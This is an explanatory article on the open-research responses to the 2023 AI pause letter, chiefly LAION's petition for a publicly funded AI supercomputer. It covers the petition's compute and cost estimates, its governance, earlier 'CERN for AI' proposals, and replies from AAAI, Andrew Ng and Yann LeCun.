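# Open-research replies to the 2023 AI pause letter, including LAION's petition for a public AI supercomputer

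## The pause letter and the demand for open research

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model at the time. On 29 March, just as the letter reached the newspapers, the German non-profit LAION opened a petition that instead asked governments to pay for an international computing facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, where researchers would build large models and study their safety in public.

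The Institute and LAION were worried about the same few companies. The Institute thought these companies were racing to build systems that nobody understood, while LAION complained that they would not let outsiders examine the systems.

### What the Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is less than two pages long and has one central demand, a six-month pause. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard would be very hard to meet in six months, and the Institute conceded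 soon afterwards that the wider programme would take longer.

Alongside the pause, the letter called for developers and policymakers to establish regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It also called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

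The Future of Life Institute wrote that its demand did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed on 31 March, it added that the call did not affect products already on the market and concerned only the very small number of developers able to train a model bigger than GPT-4. A university group working on a smaller model could have continued.

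Critics sometimes described the proposed pause as broader than it was. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH*, LAION's own text of its petition, objected to a proposal for "decelerating AI research", which is much broader than what the Institute had proposed. Read literally, the two demands could have coexisted for a while. LAION wanted open models as powerful as GPT-4, which the pause would have allowed, and no government was going to build a supercomputer of that size in six months. Both sides also wanted public money for safety research. The demands still conflicted, because the facility LAION wanted would presumably have produced models more powerful than GPT-4 once it was running, and LAION rejected slowing down as a route to safety.

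### What "more powerful than GPT-4" means

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, a computer sets these numbers by feeding data through the model, measuring the error, adjusting the numbers slightly and repeating, often for weeks. The computation runs on chips called accelerators, which LAION's petition describes as "GPUs or ASICs". GPUs are graphics processors, which turned out to suit this arithmetic, and ASICs are chips designed for a single task.

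In *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a Helmholtz interview of 27 March 2023, Mehdi Cherti, a LAION co-founder who works at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, said that even a comparatively small run quickly needs 300,000 GPU hours. That would take one GPU more than 34 years. Four thousand GPUs, roughly the number in Jülich's supercomputer JUWELS, would take a little over three days if nobody else needed the machine.

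Cherti was talking about foundation models. Earlier systems learned one task from examples that people had labelled for it, so a program for recognising plants needed hundreds of labelled pictures of each species. A foundation model first learns from a huge amount of general data through a simple task, such as judging whether a picture and a caption belong together. Other people then adapt it to many uses with few or no further examples.

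A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. Regulators who need a fixed threshold usually set it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists two such thresholds: 10^25 operations, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and 10^26 in the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

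The pause letter sets no numerical threshold for AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count. The Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers accept total training compute as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

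Measuring the pause's GPT-4 threshold by training compute was workable in principle, but only insiders knew how much compute GPT-4 had used. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave detailed exam scores, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor around the bottom tenth. It also described how OpenAI had forecast some of the model's performance from far smaller runs. It did not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or how the dataset was put together, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", though it said OpenAI planned to share more with selected third parties. To apply the threshold, someone would have had to estimate GPT-4's compute or OpenAI would have had to disclose it, so a verifiable pause needed some of the openness that LAION was demanding.

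### Three kinds of openness

People use "open" for at least three different things, and image-text models, LAION's own speciality, supply an example of each.

**Open weights** means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters and run it, whether or not the developer has published anything about how it was made. For example, OpenAI released its CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits a picture, but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most of the frontier models people casually call "open source" fall into this category. It also points out that nobody can recall weights once they are released, though a company can open a closed model later.

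**Open source**, in LAION's sense, means releasing the weights, training data and training code together. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes rebuilding CLIP on these terms, using OpenCLIP, a freely available training program, and a public dataset with as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's. The resulting models matched the originals or came close on a wide range of tests. If such a model behaves oddly, outsiders can search the data for the cause, change the data and, if they have the computing power, train the model again.

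In open science, the developer publishes methods and results but may release nothing else. Google published a paper on its image generator Imagen with the architecture and benchmark scores, but released neither the dataset nor the model. Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, argued in the Jülich interview that such limited publication leaves other scientists unable to reproduce a finding or check whether the reported abilities exist at all.

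According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is still disagreement about which components a developer must publish before a model counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, uses a looser sense than LAION's in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. This definition requires developers to release the parameters and the complete code, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, as long as they describe it. LAION's petition calls for access to the training data itself, on the ground that researchers cannot otherwise tell what a model has learned.

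A safety argument about releasing a model's weights may not apply to releasing its training data as well. Someone with the weights can test the model for dangerous behaviour, but can also remove its safeguards. Someone who also has the data can look for the origin of the behaviour.

### LAION

LAION, short for Large-scale AI Open Network, began among hobbyists. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg, met his collaborators on a chat server for AI enthusiasts around the time OpenAI presented its first image generator, DALL-E. In an April 2023 profile in Gulf News, he recalled thinking that if one to three companies ended up controlling the technology, it would have "really bad effects for society". The group became a registered non-profit association. Hahn's *Open-source AI*, an April 2023 report for the German technology site heise, counts seven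 founding members, while *The network*, LAION's current list of its people, marks eight as founders or founding members. The founders had a community of about 20,000 around them.

The volunteers' main product was LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pictures with captions, 2.32 billion of them in English. Nobody wrote the captions for the purpose. The volunteers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out every image that came with alt-text, the short description that screen readers speak aloud for blind users. Much alt-text has little to do with its picture, so they needed a filter, and for that they used OpenAI's released CLIP. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers, *u*, and a caption into another, *v*, and the cosine similarity

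cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

measures how nearly the two point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. The volunteers threw out English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. That removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates.

The dataset is "open" with two qualifications. First, LAION depended on a closed company, OpenAI, for its filter. If OpenAI had kept CLIP's weights private, as it later did with GPT-4's, LAION would have needed another way to sort the pairs. Second, LAION distributes only an index of web addresses, captions and scores. The pictures stay on other people's websites and can disappear. Schuhmann and colleagues also said in the dataset paper that this was not a finished product, and they recommended it for academic research only. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, still gave the paper an outstanding paper award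 in 2022.

One of LAION's two sources of computing power was a private donor, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who joined the group's chat and offered to pay for computing. Until then, the volunteers had worked unpaid, with a single donation from Hugging Face in 2021. Mostaque later launched Stability AI, which trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two of LAION's researchers. LAION, which warns against dependence on companies, therefore owed part of its start to a future chief executive. Mostaque's name also appears among the prominent signers of the pause letter, in the copy that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023.

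The other source was public compute, which governments pay for and researchers apply to use. Jitsev, who leads a research group at Jülich, and Cherti, who works in it, brought LAION's volunteers onto the JUWELS supercomputer, where the team trained models to validate the dataset. Jitsev and other scientists involved in LAION also applied for time on Summit, at Oak Ridge in the United States. Jitsev says in Hahn's report that only machines of this size let academics work at the scale where the research becomes interesting, and that even these were too small compared with what the industrial laboratories had. LAION's petition asks for at least 100,000 accelerators, about twenty-five times what JUWELS offered, a number that looks less fanciful because the people asking had already used up what a national supercomputer could give them.

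LAION is still at work. In 2026 LAION released an open dataset for video research, built from 13.5 million hours of footage.

### From March to June 2023

The exchange took about three months.

- **22 March.** The date on the pause letter. The Institute meant to hold it back under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added names of people who had never signed.
- **29 March.** The letter became widely known, with more than 1,100 signers in the account of Fortune (2023). LAION opened its petition the same day.
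- **31 March.** The Institute published its answers to common questions. AI ethics researchers, some of whose work the letter cites, told Reuters that it favoured imagined catastrophes over the harm AI was already doing.
- **12 April.** The Institute followed up with a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.
- **15 April.** LAION and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher officially released OpenAssistant, a chatbot that volunteers had trained as an open alternative to ChatGPT.
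- **28 April.** In LAION's *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023), an open letter to the European Parliament, the association asked lawmakers to spare open-source models from rules meant for closed ones, and asked again for public supercomputers. One supporter, Hector Geffner of RWTH Aachen University, had also signed the pause letter.
- **5 May.** The pause letter stood at 27,565 signatures. The Institute's page has since reached 31,810.
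- **28 June.** LAION's petition closed with 3,627 signatures.

The gap in signatures is large, but much of it is probably due to Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, whose names brought the pause letter wide press coverage. It is less clear what happened to the petition afterwards. LAION collected the names on openPetition, where the page for *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection ended, next to a notice that the petitioner never submitted it.

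## What LAION's petition asked for

In its petition, LAION asked for a supercomputer with at least 100,000 accelerators, the only quantity it gave. It did not specify a budget, site, opening date or way to split the cost, though its founders gave some of these details in interviews.

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia would provide the money. Schuhmann and colleagues added "other willing countries" in the text on LAION's own site. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would operate the machines, and "democratically elected institutions in the participating nations" would oversee them. Researchers would get the training data and open-source models comparable to GPT-4 that covered text, sound, video and program code. Small firms and public bodies could adapt the models and keep the weights and their own data in-house. Safety laboratories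 with graded security levels would accompany the machines and work on countermeasures to dangerous developments.

The first job was to build an open copy of GPT-4. Schuhmann told Hahn soon after the launch that enough was known to attempt one. Meta's language model LLaMA was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and he assumed GPT-4 was trained on about ten times as many. Jitsev was more careful. He thought it quite certain that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network work on any one input, but he called everything else speculation. LAION would therefore have relied on guesses about how OpenAI built the model, some of them wrong, which is one reason to want more computing power than a single successful run needs.

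In Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Alek Tarkowski pointed out that LAION wanted to democratise AI in two senses. Elected institutions would oversee its development, and anyone could obtain the resulting models. These aims conflict if the overseers want to withhold a model, and LAION proposed no rule for that case.

### Two versions of the text

LAION published the petition in two versions on the same day. On openPetition, where people signed, LAION called slowing down research a "misguided approach that might be detrimental to both objectives", meaning safety and progress. On LAION's own site, Schuhmann and colleagues called it an "understandable but untenable approach that will be detrimental to both objectives". The second version is more polite to the people who wanted a pause but more certain, with "will" instead of "might".

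The next sentence differs between the two versions in the same way. On openPetition, a slowdown "could" create a breeding ground for "obscure and potentially malicious corporate or state actors" who work in the dark, while on LAION's site corporate or state actors "will" work in the dark and are not called malicious. The openPetition text also attacks the "technological monopoly of large corporations such as Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google", but the version on LAION's site names no companies in that passage.

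The version of the petition that people signed, on openPetition, warned against impeding "AI development", while the version on LAION's own site warned against impeding "public AI development". The word "public" weakens the claim, because no public laboratory in 2023 could have trained a model large enough for the pause to stop it. Neither text is marked as a revision of the other, and LAION gave no reason for the differences.

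### How much computing power this was

In *Top researchers on the AI Act*, a second article for heise, Hahn reported an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. JUWELS had about 4,000 A100s, so it would have needed more than six weeks to do each week of GPT-4's training, even if nobody else used it.

In GPU hours, the unit in which computing centres hand out time, one week on 25,000 chips comes to

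25,000 × 24 × 7 = 4.2 million,

or fourteen of the "comparatively small" runs that Cherti had described. Schuhmann told the developer platform devmio that LAION and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had received 6 million GPU hours on Summit. That was a generous grant by academic standards, and it equals ten days of the estimated GPT-4 run, on an older generation of chip.

The German AI Association, a trade body, had found the same shortage a little earlier. Its feasibility study for the German economics ministry, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), concluded that computing large language models could fully occupy Germany's most powerful centres for almost two years. The study was part of Large European AI Models (LEAM), the association's plan for a dedicated machine.

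LAION's founders gave Hahn two reasons for requesting 100,000 accelerators, four times what GPT-4 had needed. They wanted several groups to be able to run large experiments at the same time, and they thought matching GPT-4 would not be enough to stay at the forefront in the coming years. With 100,000 accelerators, four teams could each train a model of GPT-4's size at once, or one team could attempt something four times larger. The petition asked for "at least" 100,000, but the founders told Hahn "up to" 100,000, so the number was probably a rough indication of scale rather than the result of a calculation.

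LAION's figure was too low as a forecast of what the leading companies would soon have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 machines, found that the largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 accelerators. Public machines grew more slowly. Jülich's supercomputer JUPITER has 24,000 Nvidia GPUs and has been in service since September 2025, according to Gauss-Allianz's *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)*. Germany's largest research machine therefore reached the estimated number of chips used for GPT-4 about two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, though its chips are newer.

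### One site or several

During training, each accelerator works on its own share of the data or the model, and all of them must combine their results before the next step. This repeats for weeks, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Jitsev told Hahn that only a machine in one place, with a very fast internal network, could train something of GPT-4's size in a reasonable time. He put the required delay at 100 nanoseconds per hop between points in the network. Light in a glass fibre travels about 20 metres in that time. It takes 2 milliseconds, 20,000 times as long, to travel between two computing centres 400 kilometres apart.

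Hahn's article estimated that the GPT-4 run would have taken at least ten times as long, or several months and perhaps more than a year, if OpenAI had spread it over several machines with 5,000 GPUs each. Hahn objected that, according to insiders, Microsoft had given OpenAI a large part of its Azure cloud, which has data centres in many places. Jitsev replied that OpenAI's portion must have been a single cluster, because the run could not have finished in time otherwise. That was an inference, since OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its hardware, but the German AI Association's experts agreed with the engineering argument. LEAM judged training across several centres possible in principle but very risky in practice, because it was largely untried and the links between machines were often too slow.

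Jitsev was right about the methods of 2023, but those methods can change, and the argument is now somewhat dated. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly spread a training run over several locations, because no one place can supply enough electricity.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, preferred several clusters, each about as large as the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. He accepted that every site needed a "critical mass". He worried that EU countries were unlikely to agree quickly on a common site, and that a single project could occupy the only machine for months.

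Jitsev was concerned with how much computing power one training run needs, and Schölkopf with who gets access to it, so a compromise was possible. Four sites with 25,000 accelerators each could each have handled a run of GPT-4's size without splitting it across borders. But no run could have been much larger than GPT-4's, and companies were already planning larger ones. LAION's wording leaves room for such a plan, since the petition describes one facility with "a diverse array of machines". A month later, in its open letter to the European Parliament, LAION gave the example of a "multicenter AI lighthouse" modeled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. ELLIS, the research network Schölkopf chaired, was promoting the idea.

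### What it would have cost

Schuhmann's cost estimates varied. In *AI as a Superpower*, the devmio interview he gave before the petition opened, Schuhmann (2023) thought a billion euros would probably pay for a great open-source supercomputer. In late April 2023 he told Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, an article for the news site Sifted, that governments would have to invest $1 billion to $5 billion. His slides for a talk, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, list "100k GPUS, ~5B $". But he also told Hahn that a machine with only 25,000 GPUs would cost around €2 billion, or about €80,000 per GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would cost about €8 billion, compared with about $5 billion on the slides. The euro was worth slightly more than the dollar that spring, so converting the currencies makes the gap wider.

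The LEAM budget is the most useful check because it is itemised. It lists €260 million for a machine with 4,480 A100 GPUs, including storage, network, software and support. It also includes four years of running costs, with €77 million for electricity, €36 million for 60 staff and a few million for space, for a total of €379.5 million. Another check is Colossus, a real machine larger than the one LAION proposed. Pilz and colleagues estimate its hardware cost at $7 billion.

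| Estimate | Accelerators | Price | Per accelerator | Scaled to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann, slides | 100,000 | about $5 billion | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| Schuhmann, in Hahn | 25,000 | about €2 billion | €80,000 | €8 billion |
| LEAM, hardware only | 4,480 | €260 million | €58,000 | €5.8 billion |
| LEAM, four years with power and staff | 4,480 | €379.5 million | €84,700 | €8.5 billion |
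| Colossus, hardware only, in Pilz and colleagues | 200,000 | $7 billion | $35,000 | $3.5 billion |

Schuhmann's $5 billion falls between the two hardware prices, and his €8 billion comes close to LEAM's cost for buying a machine and running it for four years. (A larger machine would not need proportionally more staff, but LEAM's figure scales to €7.7 billion even with no staff.) He may therefore have meant the purchase price when he said $5 billion and the total cost when he said €8 billion. Hahn's phrase "such a supercomputer alone" is slight evidence against this, because it sounds like a purchase price. Schuhmann may also just have been rounding in conversation.

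The low end of his range is harder to defend. At LEAM's hardware price, a billion euros would have bought about 17,000 accelerators, four times as many as JUWELS had but fewer than GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Smith's article gives no chip count for the $1 billion, so Schuhmann may have had a smaller machine in mind.

Electricity would have influenced the choice of site. Colossus draws about 300 megawatts, so 100,000 similar chips would need about 150. That electricity would cost around €460 million a year at LEAM's assumed German price of €0.35 per kilowatt hour. LEAM put Scandinavian prices at 5 to 10 cents, which would cut the bill to between €66 million and €131 million. It makes sense that the researchers Hahn asked about a location wanted cheap cooling, available energy and a cool climate.

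The facility would also have been difficult to start quickly. LEAM advised against building a new data centre, which could take three years, and recommended renting space in an existing one. That works for a machine that draws 4 megawatts, but LAION's facility would have needed 150, more than the 139 megawatts of rental capacity that LEAM said operators added in the Frankfurt region in 2021.

### Who would have run it

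The petition leaves oversight to elected institutions but doesn't name any. The structure Schuhmann described to Smith was closer to a company board. Politicians and scientists would elect a "well-curated board of directors" made up of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses, "without years of bureaucracy". The board would decide quickly who could use the machine, as long as applicants passed "basic security checks".

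Such a board would probably have acted quickly. But professors, open-source researchers and medium-sized businesses would also have been the ones applying for computing time, so the users would have been supervising themselves. Schuhmann mentioned no seats for safety specialists or representatives of the wider public. Elected politicians would have had a say in who sat on the board, which is much less oversight than the signers of LAION's petition had asked for.

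Schuhmann's conditions for using the machine also varied. In the devmio interview, he said experts and people from the open-source community would review each project, and users would have to publish all papers, models and datasets under a fully open licence. In his slides, he wanted computing power provided to companies and researchers like roads, electricity and water, which people can use without publishing anything in return. Without the publication rule, the facility would subsidise its users without necessarily adding to a public stock of models.

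LEAM warned that EU rules on state aid and competition limit how far private firms can use a computing centre that runs entirely on public money, but treat open-source projects more favourably. It therefore planned to charge companies market prices for private work and to offer open-source projects free or cheap access. Schuhmann's publication rule would have fitted European law better than his comparison with roads.

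LAION pointed to BigScience as an example of how the daily work could run. In that collaboration, many research groups shared the work of training the open language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer at a single site. LAION wanted groups to apply for time as they would at an ordinary computing centre, with priority for large joint projects.

### Earlier calls for a "CERN for AI"

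The slogan was about six years old by then. *CERN for AI*, a reading list from CLAIRE, a European association of AI laboratories, goes back to 2017 and includes a New York Times article from that July in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the proposal. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), Marcus wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale that would share its results globally, involve many disciplines and fund ambitious basic research.

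CLAIRE took up the idea in 2018. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek proposed a network of laboratories across Europe around a central hub with a large computer centre. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff, and researchers would come for limited periods, as visiting physicists do at CERN. They expected a more distributed structure than CERN's, because AI had "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility".

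That was a reasonable view in 2018. By 2023 Jitsev was arguing the opposite, that serious work on foundation models needed one very large machine in one place. If he was right, AI research had become more like particle physics, and the case for a shared machine was stronger than when people first made it.

The German AI Association started LEAM in 2021 with a narrower purpose than LAION's. It wanted a machine in Germany that would mainly serve German companies and be less than a twentieth of the size LAION later proposed. Its study runs to more than 200 pages and covers electricity contracts, door locks and company law, while LAION's text was a page or two long. The association later supported LAION's April 2023 open letter to the European Parliament. By June the phrase "Cern for AI" was common enough to draw criticism, and the Financial Times printed a letter headed "Talk of a Cern for AI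 is just rhetoric — don't be fooled".

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

The phrase can mean several things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a facility that lends computing power to any large AI project, one that works on public goods such as clean energy or medicine, and one that studies how to understand and control AI systems. LAION wanted one facility for both shared computing power and safety research. According to Hahn, LAION's founders limited the analogy with CERN to buying and operating expensive special hardware, and expected the research itself to be decentralised.

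CERN is a good comparison for the funding. Governments founded it in 1954 to pay for physics on a scale that no single country could afford. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, puts the lifetime costs of the James Webb Space Telescope and CERN's Large Hadron Collider at around $10 billion each. LAION's machine would have cost somewhat less over its first four years. It would also have been easier to build. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the collider, according to the think tank Chatham House. GPUs can be added in identical units, so LAION's facility could have opened with its first 25,000 and expanded later.

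The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, a rule that also suits LAION. The same article bars CERN from any work for military requirements. LAION did not ask for such a ban, which would have had little effect because armies can download open models.

The comparison gets worse once the machine is running. LEAM wrote off its hardware over four years and gave three to five as the usual range. If 100,000 accelerators cost €5.8 billion, replacing them every four years takes about €1.45 billion a year, excluding electricity. The machine would also have fallen behind quickly, because Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a facility that initially matched the world's largest machine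 would have a fortieth of the leader's performance after four years. CERN, by contrast, has no commercial rivals building a better collider every year. Governments would have had to treat LAION's facility as a permanent expense, but neither the petition nor Schuhmann's estimates present it that way.

The machine's output would also differ from CERN's. Physicists at CERN produce knowledge that usually takes years of further work to turn into a product, while a trained model is useful on the day of its release. Anyone can copy the model at almost no cost, including countries that paid nothing towards it and the companies LAION wanted to be independent of. LAION would have counted this wide use as a success, but free copying gives each government a reason to let the others pay. It also spreads any dangerous abilities as widely as the useful ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*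 (2023) says that any joint project that builds powerful AI in order to share it has to spread the benefits while controlling the proliferation of dangerous systems, and treats this as an open problem. The paper suggests that a laboratory devoted to safety research could get models through agreements with the leading developers. LAION needed such a large machine of its own because it wanted to avoid depending on the companies in this way.

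CERN's governance may be the hardest part to copy. Chatham House describes a council in which each member state has two delegates and one vote, and decisions are made by simple majority. A treaty gives the organisation legal immunities and direct contributions from governments, which shield it from political pressure. LAION addressed the EU and four countries. If every state had one vote, the EU's 27 members could outvote the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia combined. If the EU had a single vote, Germany and France would each have less say than Australia. Negotiators can solve such problems, but that takes time, and Schuhmann wanted governments to "act quickly". Hahn had reported in April 2023 that the AI company Anthropic expected the best-funded companies to have an unassailable lead from 2025 or 2026. Planning and construction could take up to three years, so a new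 building might not have opened until 2026 even if the governments had signed a treaty on the day LAION launched its petition.

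## Who backed the proposals, and what each reply wanted

LAION sought 10,000 signatures for its petition and collected 3,627, about a ninth of the 31,810 that the Future of Life Institute now lists for the pause letter. The comparison is slightly unfair to LAION, which stopped collecting signatures after three months, while the Institute still accepts them. But by early May 2023 the pause letter already had more than seven times LAION's final total.

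LAION's petition gained more than half of its signatures in the first month. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted more than 2,000 signers with over two months left to sign. Most of them lived in the United States or Germany, and about 1,000 came from the EU, a small number for a petition asking the EU for a machine that would cost billions.

Anyone could sign either text, so neither signature count measures what researchers thought. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) is an unofficial copy of about 1,340 early names on the pause letter. It includes the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Joseph Sifakis and well over a hundred professors, but also an electrician, a staff nurse and a bookseller. The blog copied the list in March 2023, the same month pranksters added false names, so a name that appears only there is weak evidence that the person signed.

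The Institute has since gathered many more signatures for a stronger demand. Its page shows 134,015 signatures for a September 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### The petition's named supporters

Hahn named nine prominent supporters in April 2023. Five held university or institute posts: Surya Ganguli, a theoretical physicist at Stanford; Jürgen Schmidhuber, head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA; Irina Rish, a machine learning professor in Montreal; Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt; and Konrad Koerding of the University of Pennsylvania. Three worked for companies: Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face; David Ha, head of strategy at Stability AI; and Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist at Intel. The ninth was Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable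 Diffusion, whom LAION described later that month as a doctoral candidate at LMU Munich.

Wolf worked for Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open models, and Ha worked for Stability AI, which trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data. Both firms built on open models, so a public facility that gave away models as powerful as GPT-4 would have provided them with free models to use. Intel, Bach's employer, makes chips and could have gained from LAION's call for governments to buy at least 100,000 of them, though nothing suggests that Bach spoke for the company.

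Some of the academics would have gained too. Rish had applied with Jitsev for time on government supercomputers, so she would probably have used the facility. Her support is still credible, because people who have tried to train large models on public machines know best how little those machines offer. Hahn describes none of the nine as holding a post in AI safety, which is odd for a petition that promised safety laboratories. The pause letter had many signers from that field, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

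Both sides had backers with commercial interests. Musk, the best-known signer of the pause letter, later built the world's largest AI supercomputer for his own company. Mostaque signed the letter as chief executive of Stability AI, Fortune reported, while Ha, his head of strategy, supported LAION. Their positions conflicted less than they seem to, because a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would probably not have affected an image generator. Mila, the Montreal institute, was also split. Bengio, its scientific director, and Valerie Pisano, its president, signed the pause letter, while Rish, a core member, backed LAION.

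People who cared more about public infrastructure than about language models also supported LAION. Tarkowski wrote for Open Future that the organisation had long wanted public money for key digital technologies, developed and shared as open source. He took the petition as a sign that Europe should do more than regulate commercial AI.

### The AAAI presidents

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, joined her elected successor and 17 former presidents in signing a letter that offered what they called a "balanced perspective" on progress in AI. The former presidents went back to Ed Feigenbaum, who took office in 1980.

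The letter, which doesn't mention a pause, asks governments to give scientists "sufficient resources to perform research on large-scale models", encourage good practice in risk assessment, regulate applications and stop criminal uses. It asks technology companies to find ways to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise, and to be open about their technologies and safety work. It also says AAAI and its members should do more on safety, ethics and the effects of AI on society.

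LAION could have agreed with most of this, but it and AAAI differ on what researchers should get from companies. Access in AAAI's sense can mean an account on the servers of a company that keeps the weights, decides who gets access and can withdraw it. Schuhmann had complained to Hahn that providers can change a model's behaviour without telling the customers who depend on it. A researcher with such an account might find a fault and be unable to reproduce it days later because the company had replaced the model, whereas downloaded weights would stay the same.

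AAAI's version was much easier for companies to accept, and three signers worked at large ones: Rossi at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Manuela Veloso at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It also fit nearly any policy on pausing, which may explain how 19 people with different views could sign it.

### Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun

Ng and LeCun were much blunter. Ng founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and, like Bengio, a Turing Award winner. On 7 April 2023 they held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. LeCun said the call for a delay in research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism".

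LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. He compared AI with drugs, cars and aircraft, where an agency checks what reaches the public. He thought a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that nobody should halt research because of it.

LeCun then said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development rather than research, because the company had stopped revealing how its systems worked. If so, the pause letter was aimed mostly at product development, and LeCun's remaining disagreement with the Institute was over whether the authorities should step in when a product reached people, as he wanted, or before anyone trained it.

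Ng objected mainly because he didn't believe that competing laboratories and countries would slow down when asked, and he thought a pause imposed by law would be even worse. Instead, he proposed more safety research, more transparency, auditing, and public funding for basic research. The pause letter had called for much the same, so Ng supported much of the Institute's programme but not the pause. His list didn't include the public supercomputer or the release of weights that LAION wanted.

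Ng also made an exception to the principle that research should be free. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on containment rules for some recombinant DNA experiments. Ng thought they were right because an engineered microbe could escape and infect people, but he saw no realistic risk of an AI system escaping. His disagreement with the pause letter's signers was thus partly about facts, and someone who accepted his principle but judged the danger differently could have supported a pause.

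### LAION's letter to the European Parliament

In late April, LAION turned from five potential funders to one legislature. The European Parliament was working on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and LAION feared that the draft would make open models too hard to publish. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which the association sent to about nine members on 28 April 2023, has three demands:

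1. **Open-source research must be able to comply with the Act.** Parliament should distinguish between closed models that companies offer as a service, such as GPT-4, and models whose developers release the data, the training code, the code for running the model and the trained weights. "Where appropriate", it should exempt the open models from rules written for the closed ones.
2. **Requirements should match the actual risk.** LAION objected to treating every foundation model as high-risk, since that would catch small and specialised models and models built for accessibility. It also wanted Parliament to reconsider the term "general purpose AI", which it called vague and without broad scientific support. In its view, a system's risk depends on its data, the computing power available to it and its intended use.
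3. **The EU should build large supercomputing facilities for AI research.** Researchers could then study open foundation models at full scale under public oversight. They would test the highest-risk systems, as identified by broad scientific consensus, in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment with strong security controls.

The letter gives three reasons for protecting open source. Outsiders can audit open models and find their risks, small firms can build on them without depending on a few large suppliers, and organisations can adapt them without sending private data to another company. It also warns that Europe could pass a "point-of-no-return" and become a mere consumer of foreign AI.

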